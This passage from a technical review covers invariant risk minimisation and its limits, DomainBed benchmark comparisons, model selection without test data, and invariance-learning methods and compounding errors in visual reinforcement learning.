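Colored MNIST has one unstable feature and two training domains, but real images have many unstable features, which can look stable when combined. Suppose colour and background are both unstable, and their average values for cows are 2 and 1 in one training domain and 1 and 2 in the other. The averages for camels are the negatives of these, and the noise is the same everywhere. Each feature alone is visibly unstable, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both domains, so IRM accepts it as a stable feature. In a new domain where the averages for cows are −2 and −1, a classifier that relies on the sum would mistake cows for camels.

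A third training domain with averages of 2 and 2 would expose the problem, since the sum there is 4. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general rule for normally distributed features that combine linearly into the observation. Barring coincidences, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training domains than dimensions of the unstable features. With fewer domains, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the right one, so IRM selects it. PACS has three training domains for each test domain, and its unstable features surely have more than two dimensions.

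More domains do not remove the difficulty if the observation depends on the features nonlinearly, as images do. For this case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on nearly all training images and behaves like ERM everywhere else. The share of training inputs on which it behaves like ERM is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon - 1)^2\}\Big),$$

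where $d_e$ is the number of unstable dimensions and $\epsilon > 1$ sets how large a region around the training data counts as familiar. With $d_e = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about 3 inputs in 100 trillion. No realistic dataset would reveal the difference, and the IRM penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different domain, however, nearly all inputs fall outside the familiar region. If the unstable features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor is wrong almost every time.

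The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that a network would learn it. Still, it means the IRM penalty can't guarantee good behaviour far from the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to REx and similar objectives. If one of these methods does work far from its training domains, that must be partly because of the solutions the network and its training tend to produce.

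### A penalty that is too easy to satisfy

The practical penalty is also weaker than the constraint it replaces, because it checks only whether rescaling the outputs would help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies this in a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. In one of its examples, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both training domains, while colour does so 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other, so shape is the better cue even in training.

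With the squared error, the predictor

$$0.625 \times \text{shape} + 0.331 \times \text{colour}$$

has a penalty of zero in both domains. Its losses are 0.30 and 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the best predictor that uses only shape, so IRMv1 prefers the mixture for any value of $\lambda$. If colour is right only 10% of the time at test, the mixture's loss rises to 0.76. The damage is limited to the size of the outputs here, since their sign always follows the shape and the yes-or-no answers stay 90% correct. But the penalty is zero in the test domain too, so even adding that domain to the training data would not make the penalty detect the use of colour.

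Large networks can satisfy the penalty in a more ordinary way. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, then in every training domain

$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|^2 \le 2 L \delta,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The reason is that a smooth loss that cannot fall below zero must be nearly flat when it is close to zero. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, even if it relies on colour or has memorised the labels. The problem is worst when the training domains are similar, because a single spurious feature can then produce a low loss in all of them.

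Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring each example's gradient before averaging, so that positive and negative gradients no longer cancel. They then extrapolate the penalty across domains, as REx does with the loss. In experiments on synthetic data and four image datasets, this did better than earlier variants of IRM. They acknowledge that many of those variants had failed to beat well-tuned ERM, so beating them is a modest standard.

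### DomainBed and later comparisons

By 2020, papers regularly introduced methods that appeared to beat ERM, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, to compare them on equal terms. It covered nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, group-robust training and several forms of feature matching, on seven image datasets. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

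With settings chosen on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains. CORAL scored highest at 67.2%, while domain-adversarial training averaged 66.4%, IRM 66.0% and group-robust training 65.5%. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% compared with the earlier 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. Many earlier methods probably appeared to improve on ERM because they were compared with a weak version of it.

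Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a reason to expect ERM to do well on photographs. People label a photograph by looking at it, so the correct label for a given image is usually the same in every domain. A large enough network trained with ERM on varied enough data can therefore learn a rule that works in every domain. Colored MNIST is different because its random label flips make shape an imperfect guide to the label, so colour continues to help a network predict the training labels.

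Methods designed for correlation shifts can do much better on such data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, first train a network to guess an image's domain from the image and its label, which encourages it to pick up features such as colour. They then pair each training image with one that has similar values of these features but a different label, so that colour no longer predicts the label. This method averaged 71.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST under the DomainBed rules and reached 69.7% in the domain where the link between colour and label reverses. The optimum is 75%. Its other successes were also on datasets where a known attribute's relation to the label changed, so they don't show that it would help with new appearances.

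The evidence in 2026 is more mixed than the claim that "nothing beats ERM" suggests. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods on data that combine several types of signal, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose all settings using data from the training domains. The table gives average accuracy for ERM, two of the specialised methods and a network trained directly on the target domain.

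| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is best everywhere. MBCD was the best method for kitchen actions with video and sound but the worst for motor faults. Their results for MOOSA are more favourable than this conclusion suggests, because its average accuracy was 1 to 8 points higher than ERM's in all ten combinations of dataset and signals with several training domains.

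MOOSA learns partly by predicting one type of signal from another, which can't be done with a single still image, so its results are weak evidence about image classifiers or image policies. For still images, neither IRM nor feature matching has reliably outperformed well-tuned ERM across different kinds of shift.

### Test domains that pretraining has already covered

A test on sketches measures generalisation to an unseen domain only if the network has not already trained on sketches. This was a concern even in DomainBed, where most of the networks had first trained on ImageNet photographs. When photographs were the hidden domain of PACS, ERM reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. Photographs may be easier to classify, but the earlier training on ImageNet may also have raised the score.

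Models trained on data from the whole web make the problem much larger. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions. Its training data probably include drawings, paintings and clip art like those in most standard tests. Retraining CLIP without them would be extremely expensive, so Son and colleagues tried to make it forget them. Using DomainNet, a dataset of images in six styles, they trained CLIP so that a second network could not distinguish its features for these images from the features of random noise. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on other captioned images to preserve CLIP's general abilities.

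| Test images | Original CLIP | Extra training only | Extra training and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Forgetting lowered CLIP's score by 14 points on clip art and about 12 on sketches, but by only 3 on ImageNet. This fits the idea that CLIP's success on these styles depends on having seen them. It does not measure how CLIP would do if it had never seen them, because making images resemble noise can also destroy features that CLIP would have learned from other data. The lower scores on the 33 other datasets suggest that some such features were destroyed.

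Son and colleagues also trained the original CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on the 33 datasets. The more a dataset differed from ImageNet in its images and class names, the worse CLIP did on it (correlation −0.76). They cite earlier work in which retraining CLIP on cleaner data reduced its performance on unfamiliar images. Nobody has established exactly how much of each standard test such models have seen, but we can no longer assume that a high score on PACS or DomainNet shows success on an unseen domain.

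Wide coverage helps someone who only wants a working classifier. It reduces diversity shift much more than correlation shift. Li and colleagues found the same difference when they tested large pretrained models.

### Choosing a model without test data

Every method has settings to choose, such as $\lambda$ in IRM, and produces many versions of the network in the course of training. In ordinary supervised learning, researchers choose among these with validation data that resemble the test data. Domain generalisation rules that out, since nobody has data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three procedures:

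1. Training-domain validation sets aside some examples from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with one training domain missing, measures accuracy on that domain and repeats this for each domain in turn. The settings with the best average then go into a final model trained on all the domains. This assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains roughly as they differ from each other.
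3. Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison and do not consider it a valid benchmark procedure.

On Colored MNIST, the choice of procedure mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The scores below are averaged across the dataset's three domains, with each held out in turn, so they are not comparable with the earlier accuracies, which were for the reversed domain alone.

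| Procedure | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Training-domain validation fails when colour reverses because it uses data in which colour still predicts the label. It gives the colour rule 85% and the shape rule 75%, and so rejects a model that has learned to ignore colour. Test-domain validation picks the right model, but only by using test labels to detect the reversal, which the method was supposed to do without. IRM gained 18 points from test-domain validation and ERM gained 6.5, so the procedure doesn't help all methods equally. IRM's small lead in the seven-dataset average came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets,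 ERM was ahead by 1.8 points.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Colored MNIST results in their comparison came from tuning on the test set. REx scored 52.1%, practically the same as ERM, when they ran it under the DomainBed rules with training-domain validation. The penalties can lead to the right solution, but researchers can't tell from the usual validation data when this has happened.

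An example from Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, shows how much can depend on a single setting. Three classifiers have these error rates:

| Features used | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the label and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes of the label only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
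| A stable effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Training-domain validation picks the classifier that fails at test. With error rates as the loss, REx picks the same classifier if $\beta$ is below 240, the nearly perfect one if $\beta$ is between 240 and 3,200, and the one with a constant error of 20% if $\beta$ is higher. The training errors don't show which range is right, because that depends on how the unknown domain will differ from the training domains.

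Li and colleagues partly solve this problem by applying their pairing of images to the validation data as well, so that each colour occurs equally often with both labels. The colour rule then scores about 50% and the shape rule about 75%, so the shape rule does better in validation without any test data being used. This works only if the method has correctly identified the unstable feature, which requires training domains in which that feature's relation to the label varies.

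### Checkpoints and settings in visual reinforcement learning

The KAGE-Bench scores reported earlier use each run's best test value, so by these standards they come from test-domain validation. Even DomainBed's test-domain procedure was stricter, because it allowed only 20 evaluations on the test domain for each algorithm and used only the final version of each network.

Checking test performance often during training and reporting the best result raises the score even if the policy never improves. Suppose a policy's true success rate at test is 0.10 throughout training, and each check runs 128 episodes. A single check typically differs from the true rate by about 0.03, and the best of 50 independent checks would average about 0.16. Averaging over ten runs does not remove this excess, because each run contributes its own maximum.

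Such a figure can serve as an upper limit, but it is a poor basis for comparing remedies because it favours unstable methods. A method whose test success swings between 0.2 and 0.6 would score 0.6 and beat one that stays at 0.4, although a user without test data would do no better on average with the unstable method.

Practice elsewhere in visual reinforcement learning varies. Cobbe and colleagues reported their CoinRun results after a fixed 256 million training steps, a rule that doesn't require looking at the test levels. Zelezetsky and colleagues used the best noise strength and schedule for each Procgen game. When Krueger and colleagues applied REx to policies, they tuned the settings on a pole swing-up task, then tested on walking and finger-spinning. This keeps the tested tasks out of the tuning, but it assumes that settings that work well on one task also work well on another.

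Leave-one-domain-out validation would also suit policies that train under several renderers. With red, green and blue backgrounds, a researcher could train on each pair of colours, choose the settings that do best on the colour left out, train a final policy on all three and test it once on purple. This takes three extra training runs for every combination of settings, which requires a lot of compute in reinforcement learning. The method cannot be used for a policy that trains only on black, because there is no second background to hold out.

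## Learning invariances from several environments in reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so methods that apply this idea need something else to hold constant across environments. Researchers have tried the rewards and dynamics, the best action, the distribution of the encoder's features, and the sequence of future rewards.

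### When two images count as the same

Most of these methods assume a block MDP, the family of environments described earlier that differ only in their observation functions and in which every image reveals its latent state. The agent never sees that state, so it needs a test based on what it can observe. Bisimulation, the notion behind the kitchen with the changed wallpaper, supplies one. Two observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$ of bisimilar observations,

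$$R(x_1, a) = R(x_2, a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(G \mid x_1, a) = P(G \mid x_2, a).$$

The second condition depends on the same groups that the definition creates, so it covers rewards any number of steps ahead. If two images have the same reward now but lead to different rewards three steps later, their successors fall into different groups and the images are not bisimilar.

Exact equality is too strict for a neural network, so many methods use a distance instead. The distance between two observations is the difference in their rewards plus a weighted distance between their likely successors, and training arranges the latent vectors to match these distances. Practical versions compare only the actions that the current policy takes, which keeps the calculation manageable. Luo, Ni and colleagues point out in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) that such a distance can still depend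 on the background. Suppose a policy jumps over a gap when the background is black but walks into it when the background is purple. The two images show the same state, but they lead to different outcomes under this policy, so the method teaches the encoder to represent them differently.

### All the causes of the reward

Zhang and colleagues used invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that finds the direct causes of a target variable, to identify the relevant features. The method searches for a set of variables that predicts the target by the same formula in every environment. A formula based on the true causes stays correct when something else changes, but relying on a spurious variable usually makes it fail.

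A policy needs the variables that affect future rewards as well as those that directly determine the current one. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. An upright pole earns the same immediate reward whether it is at rest or swinging quickly through the vertical. But the swinging pole will soon fall unless the cart moves, so the two situations have different returns. The policy therefore also needs the velocities, which affect the next position and angle and, through them, the next reward.

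Zhang and colleagues prove that the right set contains all causal ancestors of the reward, meaning its direct causes, their causes and so on. Observations that agree on these variables are bisimilar in every environment of the family. Their algorithm, called MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction), finds the ancestors by working backwards:

1. Take the reward as the target and find its direct causes.
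2. Take each of these variables at the next time step as a new target and find its causes in the current step.
3. Repeat until no new variables appear.

In CartPole, the first round would find the position and angle, and the second would add the velocities.

The theorem needs three assumptions. Each observation must reveal its latent state. Variables may influence one another only from one time step to the next. Each environment must arise from an intervention on a single observed variable that is not an ancestor of the reward. This setup fits a list of sensor readings better than an image, where new wallpaper changes thousands of pixels and no pixel corresponds to the cart's position. The algorithm also assumes linear relationships, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

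In a test with three variables, $x_3$ was a noisy copy of the previous value of $x_2$ and did not influence anything else. MISA used data from three training environments to select $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a predictor that used only these had no generalisation error. An ordinary linear predictor kept a small weight on $x_3$, and even a weight of 0.01 adds an error of 10 if a new environment sets $x_3$ to 1,000.

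For learned features, Zhang and colleagues bound the error in the estimated value of an action:

$$|Q^\pi(x, a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(x), a)| \le \frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the true expected return after taking action $a$, and $\bar Q^\pi$ is the value computed from the encoder's features $\phi(x)$. $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the largest errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next features, and $L$ limits how fast the value can change with the features. If both errors are 0.01, $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 2, compared with a return of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step. The largest errors are taken over all images, including those from unseen environments, so more training data lowers the bound only if the encoder also handles new images correctly.

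### MISA with images

The version of MISA for images replaces the causal search with a neural network. One encoder extracts features that all environments share, and another extracts features specific to each environment. The two sets of features together must predict the next image, while the shared features alone must predict the reward. A classifier $C$ tries to guess the environment from the shared features, and the shared encoder $\phi$ learns to make that guess as uncertain as possible. The loss is

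$$J = J_{\text{image}} + \alpha_R J_{\text{reward}} - \alpha_C H(C(\phi)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the guess. The theorem about ancestors doesn't cover this version. Its pressure towards invariance comes from the classifier, which is a form of the feature matching described earlier for supervised learning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the simulated cheetah, with two background colours in training and two others at test. It predicted the test environments more accurately than a model trained on the pooled data or one trained with IRM, which was hard to tune. In an imitation task with two training camera angles and a third at test, its errors in predicting an expert's actions grew more slowly than the baselines' errors. Neither experiment measured the return of a policy trained on rewards.

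The only reinforcement learning experiment used state variables instead of images. The task was to swing up a pole. The observation included an extra copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test. Only the true variable was noisy, which encouraged the policy to rely on the copy. MISA had a much smaller generalisation gap than SAC trained on both environments together, or SAC with an IRM penalty. This shows that the idea can work during reinforcement learning when the spurious feature is a separate number in the input.

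### A policy that is optimal in every environment

MISA has to model the dynamics, although a policy may need to know only which actions work. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, therefore apply the IRM constraint directly to the policy. Their method, IPO, seeks features $\Phi$ and a policy head $\pi$ that solve

$$\max_{\Phi, \pi} \sum_{d} R^d(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} R^d(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } d,$$

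where $R^d$ is the expected return in environment $d$. To approximate this, IPO gives each environment its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of them. The environments take turns. Each one updates its own policy to raise the average policy's return in that environment, while the others stay fixed. The search has reached a solution when no environment can gain by changing its policy alone. In most of the experiments, $\Phi$ simply passed the observation through unchanged.

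In a block MDP, IPO and plain training have the same ideal solutions, provided the network can represent one. A policy that decodes the latent state is optimal in every environment, so only policies that are optimal in each training environment can reach the highest average return, and IPO's constraint allows all of these. In Colored MNIST, the ideal solutions differed because some labels were randomly flipped. If IPO generalises better in a block MDP, its updates must either lead to a different one of the shared solutions or stop at a better policy before reaching one.

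The linear control problem with level-specific features, discussed earlier, fits this description. Sonar and colleagues used 20 state variables and 1,000 irrelevant features. The table gives the average cost in a new environment. Lower is better, and a controller with direct access to the state has a cost of 32.1.

| Training environments | Plain gradient descent | Gradient descent, two-layer policy | IPO |
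|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 75.3 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 |

IPO did best throughout. Adding a layer to the policy also helped a lot, and this simpler change did about as well with ten environments as IPO did with five.

The other two experiments are less convincing. In a small grid world, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was tested with grey ones. IPO scored 0.85 with grey keys and PPO 0.80, after both had scored 0.94 in training. The difference could be due to chance, because PPO's results had a standard deviation of 0.12 over ten runs. The agent also received colours as numbers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the test involved no camera images.

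In the last experiment, a simulated robot learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1 and then faced friction of up to 1.5. At the highest friction, IPO succeeded 81.0% of the time and PPO 78.2%, with standard deviations of about 13 points over five runs. IPO learned the more robust technique of hooking the handle in all five runs, while PPO usually pulled with the outside of the hook. Because friction is part of the dynamics, this experiment doesn't test a visual shift.

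### Features that do not reveal the environment

In *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021) trained policies on images from several environments. Their method, DARL, adds domain-adversarial training to SAC. It trains a classifier to recognise the background, and trains the encoder to minimise the critic's usual error while making the background harder to classify.

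A gradient reversal layer between encoder and classifier produces both effects in one update. It passes the latent vector $z$ on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on its way back to the encoder. The combined loss is

$$L = L_Q + \beta L_D, \qquad L_D = -\ln P(y \mid z),$$

where $L_Q$ is the critic's error and $P(y \mid z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct background $y$. The classifier learns to lower $L_D$, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to raise it. With four equally common backgrounds, a classifier that can only guess has a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The strength $\lambda$ starts at zero, so that an untrained classifier doesn't disturb the encoder, and reaches 0.99 after half a million steps.

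In each of four DeepMind Control Suite tasks, DARL was trained on four still backgrounds and tested on two others. It earned more reward in the test environments than DrQ or SAC with randomly cropped images. DARL is the same algorithm as this SAC baseline with a classifier added, so comparing them tests the classifier's effect, although each result comes from only three runs. The classifier adds little training time, with an episode taking 23.4 seconds instead of 20.4.

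Li and colleagues then tested the same policies with moving backgrounds. For each method, they looked at the environment whose latent vectors were furthest from those in training. In the cheetah task, SAC lost 74.1% of its performance there and DARL lost 23.5%. That environment could differ between the methods, so the two figures may come from different videos.

### Predicting rewards from a fixed sequence of actions

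MISA and other methods learn partly by predicting what the agent will see next. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, object that this can teach the encoder about the background. If the latent state is $s$ and the background is $b$, the probability of the next observation $o'$ and reward $r$ is

$$p^e(o', r \mid o, a) = p(s', r \mid s, a)\; q^e(b' \mid b).$$

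The second factor describes how the background changes. When a video plays behind the agent, a network can predict the next image better by learning how the video moves.

Future rewards don't have this problem if the actions are fixed in advance. Whatever the background, the same state and the same actions lead to the same distribution of rewards. The method, called CRESP, trains the encoder to predict this distribution for the next $T$ steps by minimising

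$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\Psi(\omega;\, \phi(o),\, a_1, \dots, a_T) - e^{i\langle \omega,\, r\rangle}\Big|^2,$$

where $\Psi$ is the prediction network, $\omega$ is a list of random numbers and $\langle \omega, r \rangle$ is a discounted sum of the rewards weighted by those numbers. The average of the exponential, known as the characteristic function, determines the whole distribution of reward sequences. A network that predicted only average rewards could not distinguish a state that always yields 1 from a state that yields 0 or 2 with equal probability.

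Features that predict $T$ rewards perfectly allow a policy whose value is within $2\gamma^T \bar r/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum, if rewards lie between $-\bar r$ and $\bar r$. CRESP uses $T = 5$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar r = 1$, the bound is about 190, while the largest possible difference between any two values is 200. Reducing the bound to 1 would require $T$ to be more than 500. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing at $T = 5$, and the support for CRESP comes from its experiments.

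Wang and colleagues trained agents in one, two or three environments with moving backgrounds or changing object colours, then tested them in unseen environments. DrQ is the natural baseline because CRESP uses the same network design and random cropping. CRESP-T is an enhanced version of CRESP that uses a transformer as the prediction network. The table shows average returns over six tasks.

| Method | Backgrounds: 1 | 2 | 3 | Colours: 1 | 2 | 3 |
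|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRESP-T | 454 | 680 | 672 | 461 | 560 | 544 |
| CRESP | 439 | 649 | 674 | 444 | 526 | 455 |
| DrQ | 499 | 566 | 635 | 402 | 350 | 378 |
| MISA | – | 269 | – | – | 147 | – |
| SAC | 223 | 191 | 195 | 161 | 122 | 118 |

With a single training background, DrQ outperformed CRESP. CRESP led by 83 points with two backgrounds and by 39 with three. Most of the standard errors for these three methods are between 50 and 80 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. CRESP's advantage was larger for colours, where extra training environments did not help DrQ.

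MISA did somewhat better than SAC but far worse than DrQ. Its good results on prediction and on state variables did not carry over to policies that learn from images.

The reported scores for CRESP may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues chose the length $T$ for CRESP-T by comparing scores in unseen test environments on two of the tasks. This is a form of test-domain validation.

### When every training environment has the same spurious feature

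All these methods need training environments that differ in the irrelevant variables that could change at test. Zhang and colleagues prove that a representation that includes a variable with the same value in every training environment can appear valid during training but fail when that variable changes at test. For example, if the background is black in every training environment, training never tests how its colour affects the policy.

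A feature that varies can be just as hard to detect. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a driving agent that relies on the colour of the sky and fails in overcast Seattle. Suppose that in every training city, a grey sky always comes with slow traffic, so braking under a grey sky is always right. Invariant causal prediction may identify the sky's colour as a cause of the reward, because the relation between them never changes. A policy that brakes under a grey sky meets IPO's criterion, because it is optimal in every training city. If grey skies are equally common everywhere, they don't help DARL's classifier identify the city, so DARL doesn't train the encoder to remove them. CRESP may even train the encoder to keep the sky's colour, since it predicts future rewards.

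More environments help only if the correlation between the sky and the traffic breaks in at least one of them. The image experiments described here used at most four training environments, with backgrounds or colours chosen to differ visibly. They show that a method can remove an irrelevant feature that was deliberately varied across training environments, but not that it would discover an unexpected one.

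### When the difference between environments matters

Sometimes a feature that identifies the environment also matters to the task, as snow does for a self-driving car that has to brake. If one training environment is snowy and the other dry, the whiteness of the road reveals the environment, so DARL pushes the encoder to discard it. The policy then has to brake the same way on both roads. Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that one policy on the shared features is optimal in every environment.

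IPO and CRESP do not push the agent to discard the whiteness in this way. IPO requires a policy that is optimal in both environments, and a policy that brakes earlier on white roads can be. CRESP has to predict rewards, and the same braking actions produce different rewards on the two surfaces. MISA's causal search may still find the right variables, but Zhang and colleagues note that these no longer form a valid representation across all environments, because the dynamics differ.

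Conflicts can also arise when only the background differs, because the policy influences which states appear in the data. Suppose that early in training the agent usually gets past the first obstacle on red but gets stuck there on blue. If 80% of the red images and 20% of the blue ones show the later part of the course, a classifier can guess the colour correctly 80% of the time from the agent's position alone. Training with DARL then favours hiding the position, which the policy needs. The conflict disappears if the agent learns to behave the same way on both colours, but pressure from the classifier may make that harder.

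### Comparisons with plain training

DomainBed showed that most of the apparent gains in supervised learning could disappear when methods were compared with strong baselines. The closest recent equivalent in reinforcement learning is the study by Luo and colleagues, which compared five methods based on bisimulation-like distances with SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP uses no such distances and adds two simple training tasks to SAC, predicting the reward and the next latent vector. The study covered 370 combinations of task and distraction, all with the same basic agent.

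On 14 image tasks, a distance-based method called RAP usually did best, but SAC and DeepMDP were competitive, including on unseen backgrounds. DBC, the distance-based method researchers most often compare against, was consistently the worst, so beating it is weak evidence for a new method. The popular test with grey videos was also too easy, since even SAC's performance dropped little when the videos changed. Colour videos were harder, and every method did poorly when a still background image was replaced with a new one.

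Details unrelated to invariance had large effects. Layer normalisation, which rescales the latent vector, raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 on a task in which a simulated finger turns an object. SimSR, the best distance-based method on tasks with state variables, scored 917 with layer normalisation.

Luo and colleagues also measured how well the encoders ignored distractions. They compared the average latent distance between two observations of the same state, $d_{\text{same}}$, with the average distance between random observations, $d_{\text{random}}$:

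$$\text{denoising factor} = \frac{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{random}} + d_{\text{same}}}.$$

A perfect encoder scores 1. Encoders trained only to match bisimulation-like distances filtered out some of the noise, but those trained to predict their own next latent vector did better. Adding the distances to that prediction task generally did not help further.

This seems to conflict with CRESP's case against learning from transitions, since Wang and colleagues found that such training made generalisation worse. But their experiment used moving backgrounds and trained the encoder to match each image with a later one from the same episode, a task the background helps with. Luo and colleagues measured denoising on state variables mixed with random noise, where the noise at one step gives no information about the next.

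The study used each method's original settings instead of retuning them all, so it is less strict than DomainBed. It also didn't include MISA, IPO, DARL or CRESP. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to test these four against equally tuned plain training on the same environments. The LSP experiments of November 2026 covered nine other methods on Procgen. Zelezetsky and colleagues discuss IPO and REx as related work but tested neither.

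The recent method VIGOR doesn't need the varied training environments that IPO and DARL depend on, because it trains only on the original, undistracted scene and alters those images itself. According to the *VIGOR* paper, earlier invariant methods for agents with a learned world model usually had to be trained with distractions or adapt at test time.

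## Where reinforcement learning departs from the supervised problem

Unlike an image classifier, a policy acts many times in a row, collects its own training data and learns from estimates that keep changing. These differences all affect how well it performs when its environment has a new appearance. Methods such as IPO and DARL apply ideas from classification to policies, as if choosing an action were like labelling a photograph.

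### Errors over an episode

A new background that makes a classifier wrong on an extra 1% of photographs lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. If the same background makes a policy commit a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, the policy's chance of surviving $T$ steps is $0.99^T$. That is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500, the length of a KAGE-Bench episode.

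A small error can take the agent into a situation it rarely met in training, where it is more likely to err again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes these compounding errors in robots that learn by imitating an expert. In DAgger, the standard remedy, the learned policy acts, the expert gives the right actions for the states the policy reached, and the policy is retrained on those answers.

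In *Where to Look* (2026), a model had to reach a target viewpoint by choosing one move at a time. It matched the expert's action in 72.1% of single steps but succeeded in only 9.4% of episodes, which lasted roughly 30 decisions. If mismatches had been independent and any one of them had caused failure, about 0.005% of episodes would have succeeded. Either many mismatches must not have caused failure, or most of them must have occurred in the same episodes. The images were not altered, so the gap between step accuracy and episode success comes from acting in sequence.

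Whether errors grow depends on how the agent and its environment respond to them. Let $x_t$ be the agent's deviation from its intended path, starting at zero, and let the policy add an error $e$ at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t + e.$$

The total deviation levels off at $10e$ when $k = 0.9$, because corrections shrink the old deviation at each step, but it exceeds $2{,}600e$ after 100 steps when $k = 1.05$. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that imitation with simple policies can produce this exponential growth even when the system is stable under the expert's control. Growth is at most polynomial with discrete actions of the kind language models produce. In continuous control, sufficiently varied expert data can prevent exponential growth.

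Feedback can therefore make a policy more tolerant of errors than a classifier, which cannot correct its answer. *Closed-Loop Action Chunks with Dynamic Corrections for Training-Free Diffusion Policy* (2026) compares a robot policy that adjusts its actions using new camera images with one that carries out a planned sequence of actions without them. Under the mildest disturbances, the policy with feedback succeeded slightly less often (84.6% against 88.4%), but under stronger ones it succeeded more often (76.1% against 58.2%, and 61.6% against 52.8%). These disturbances changed the physical situation but left the camera images reliable.

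A visual shift can corrupt the feedback an agent uses to correct its errors. Suppose a new background makes the agent perceive itself as 5 units to the right of its true position. It will move until the perceived error is zero and end up 5 units too far to the left, however often it looks. Random misreadings could cancel out over several frames, but a constant one can't. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) found a similar limit with persistent errors in the readings that robot policies act on. Some policies seemed protected in tests where they didn't control the robot, but none stayed protected once they did. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), fresh camera images helped robot policies less after a disturbance during the task than in undisturbed runs, and making the policies retry lowered average success.

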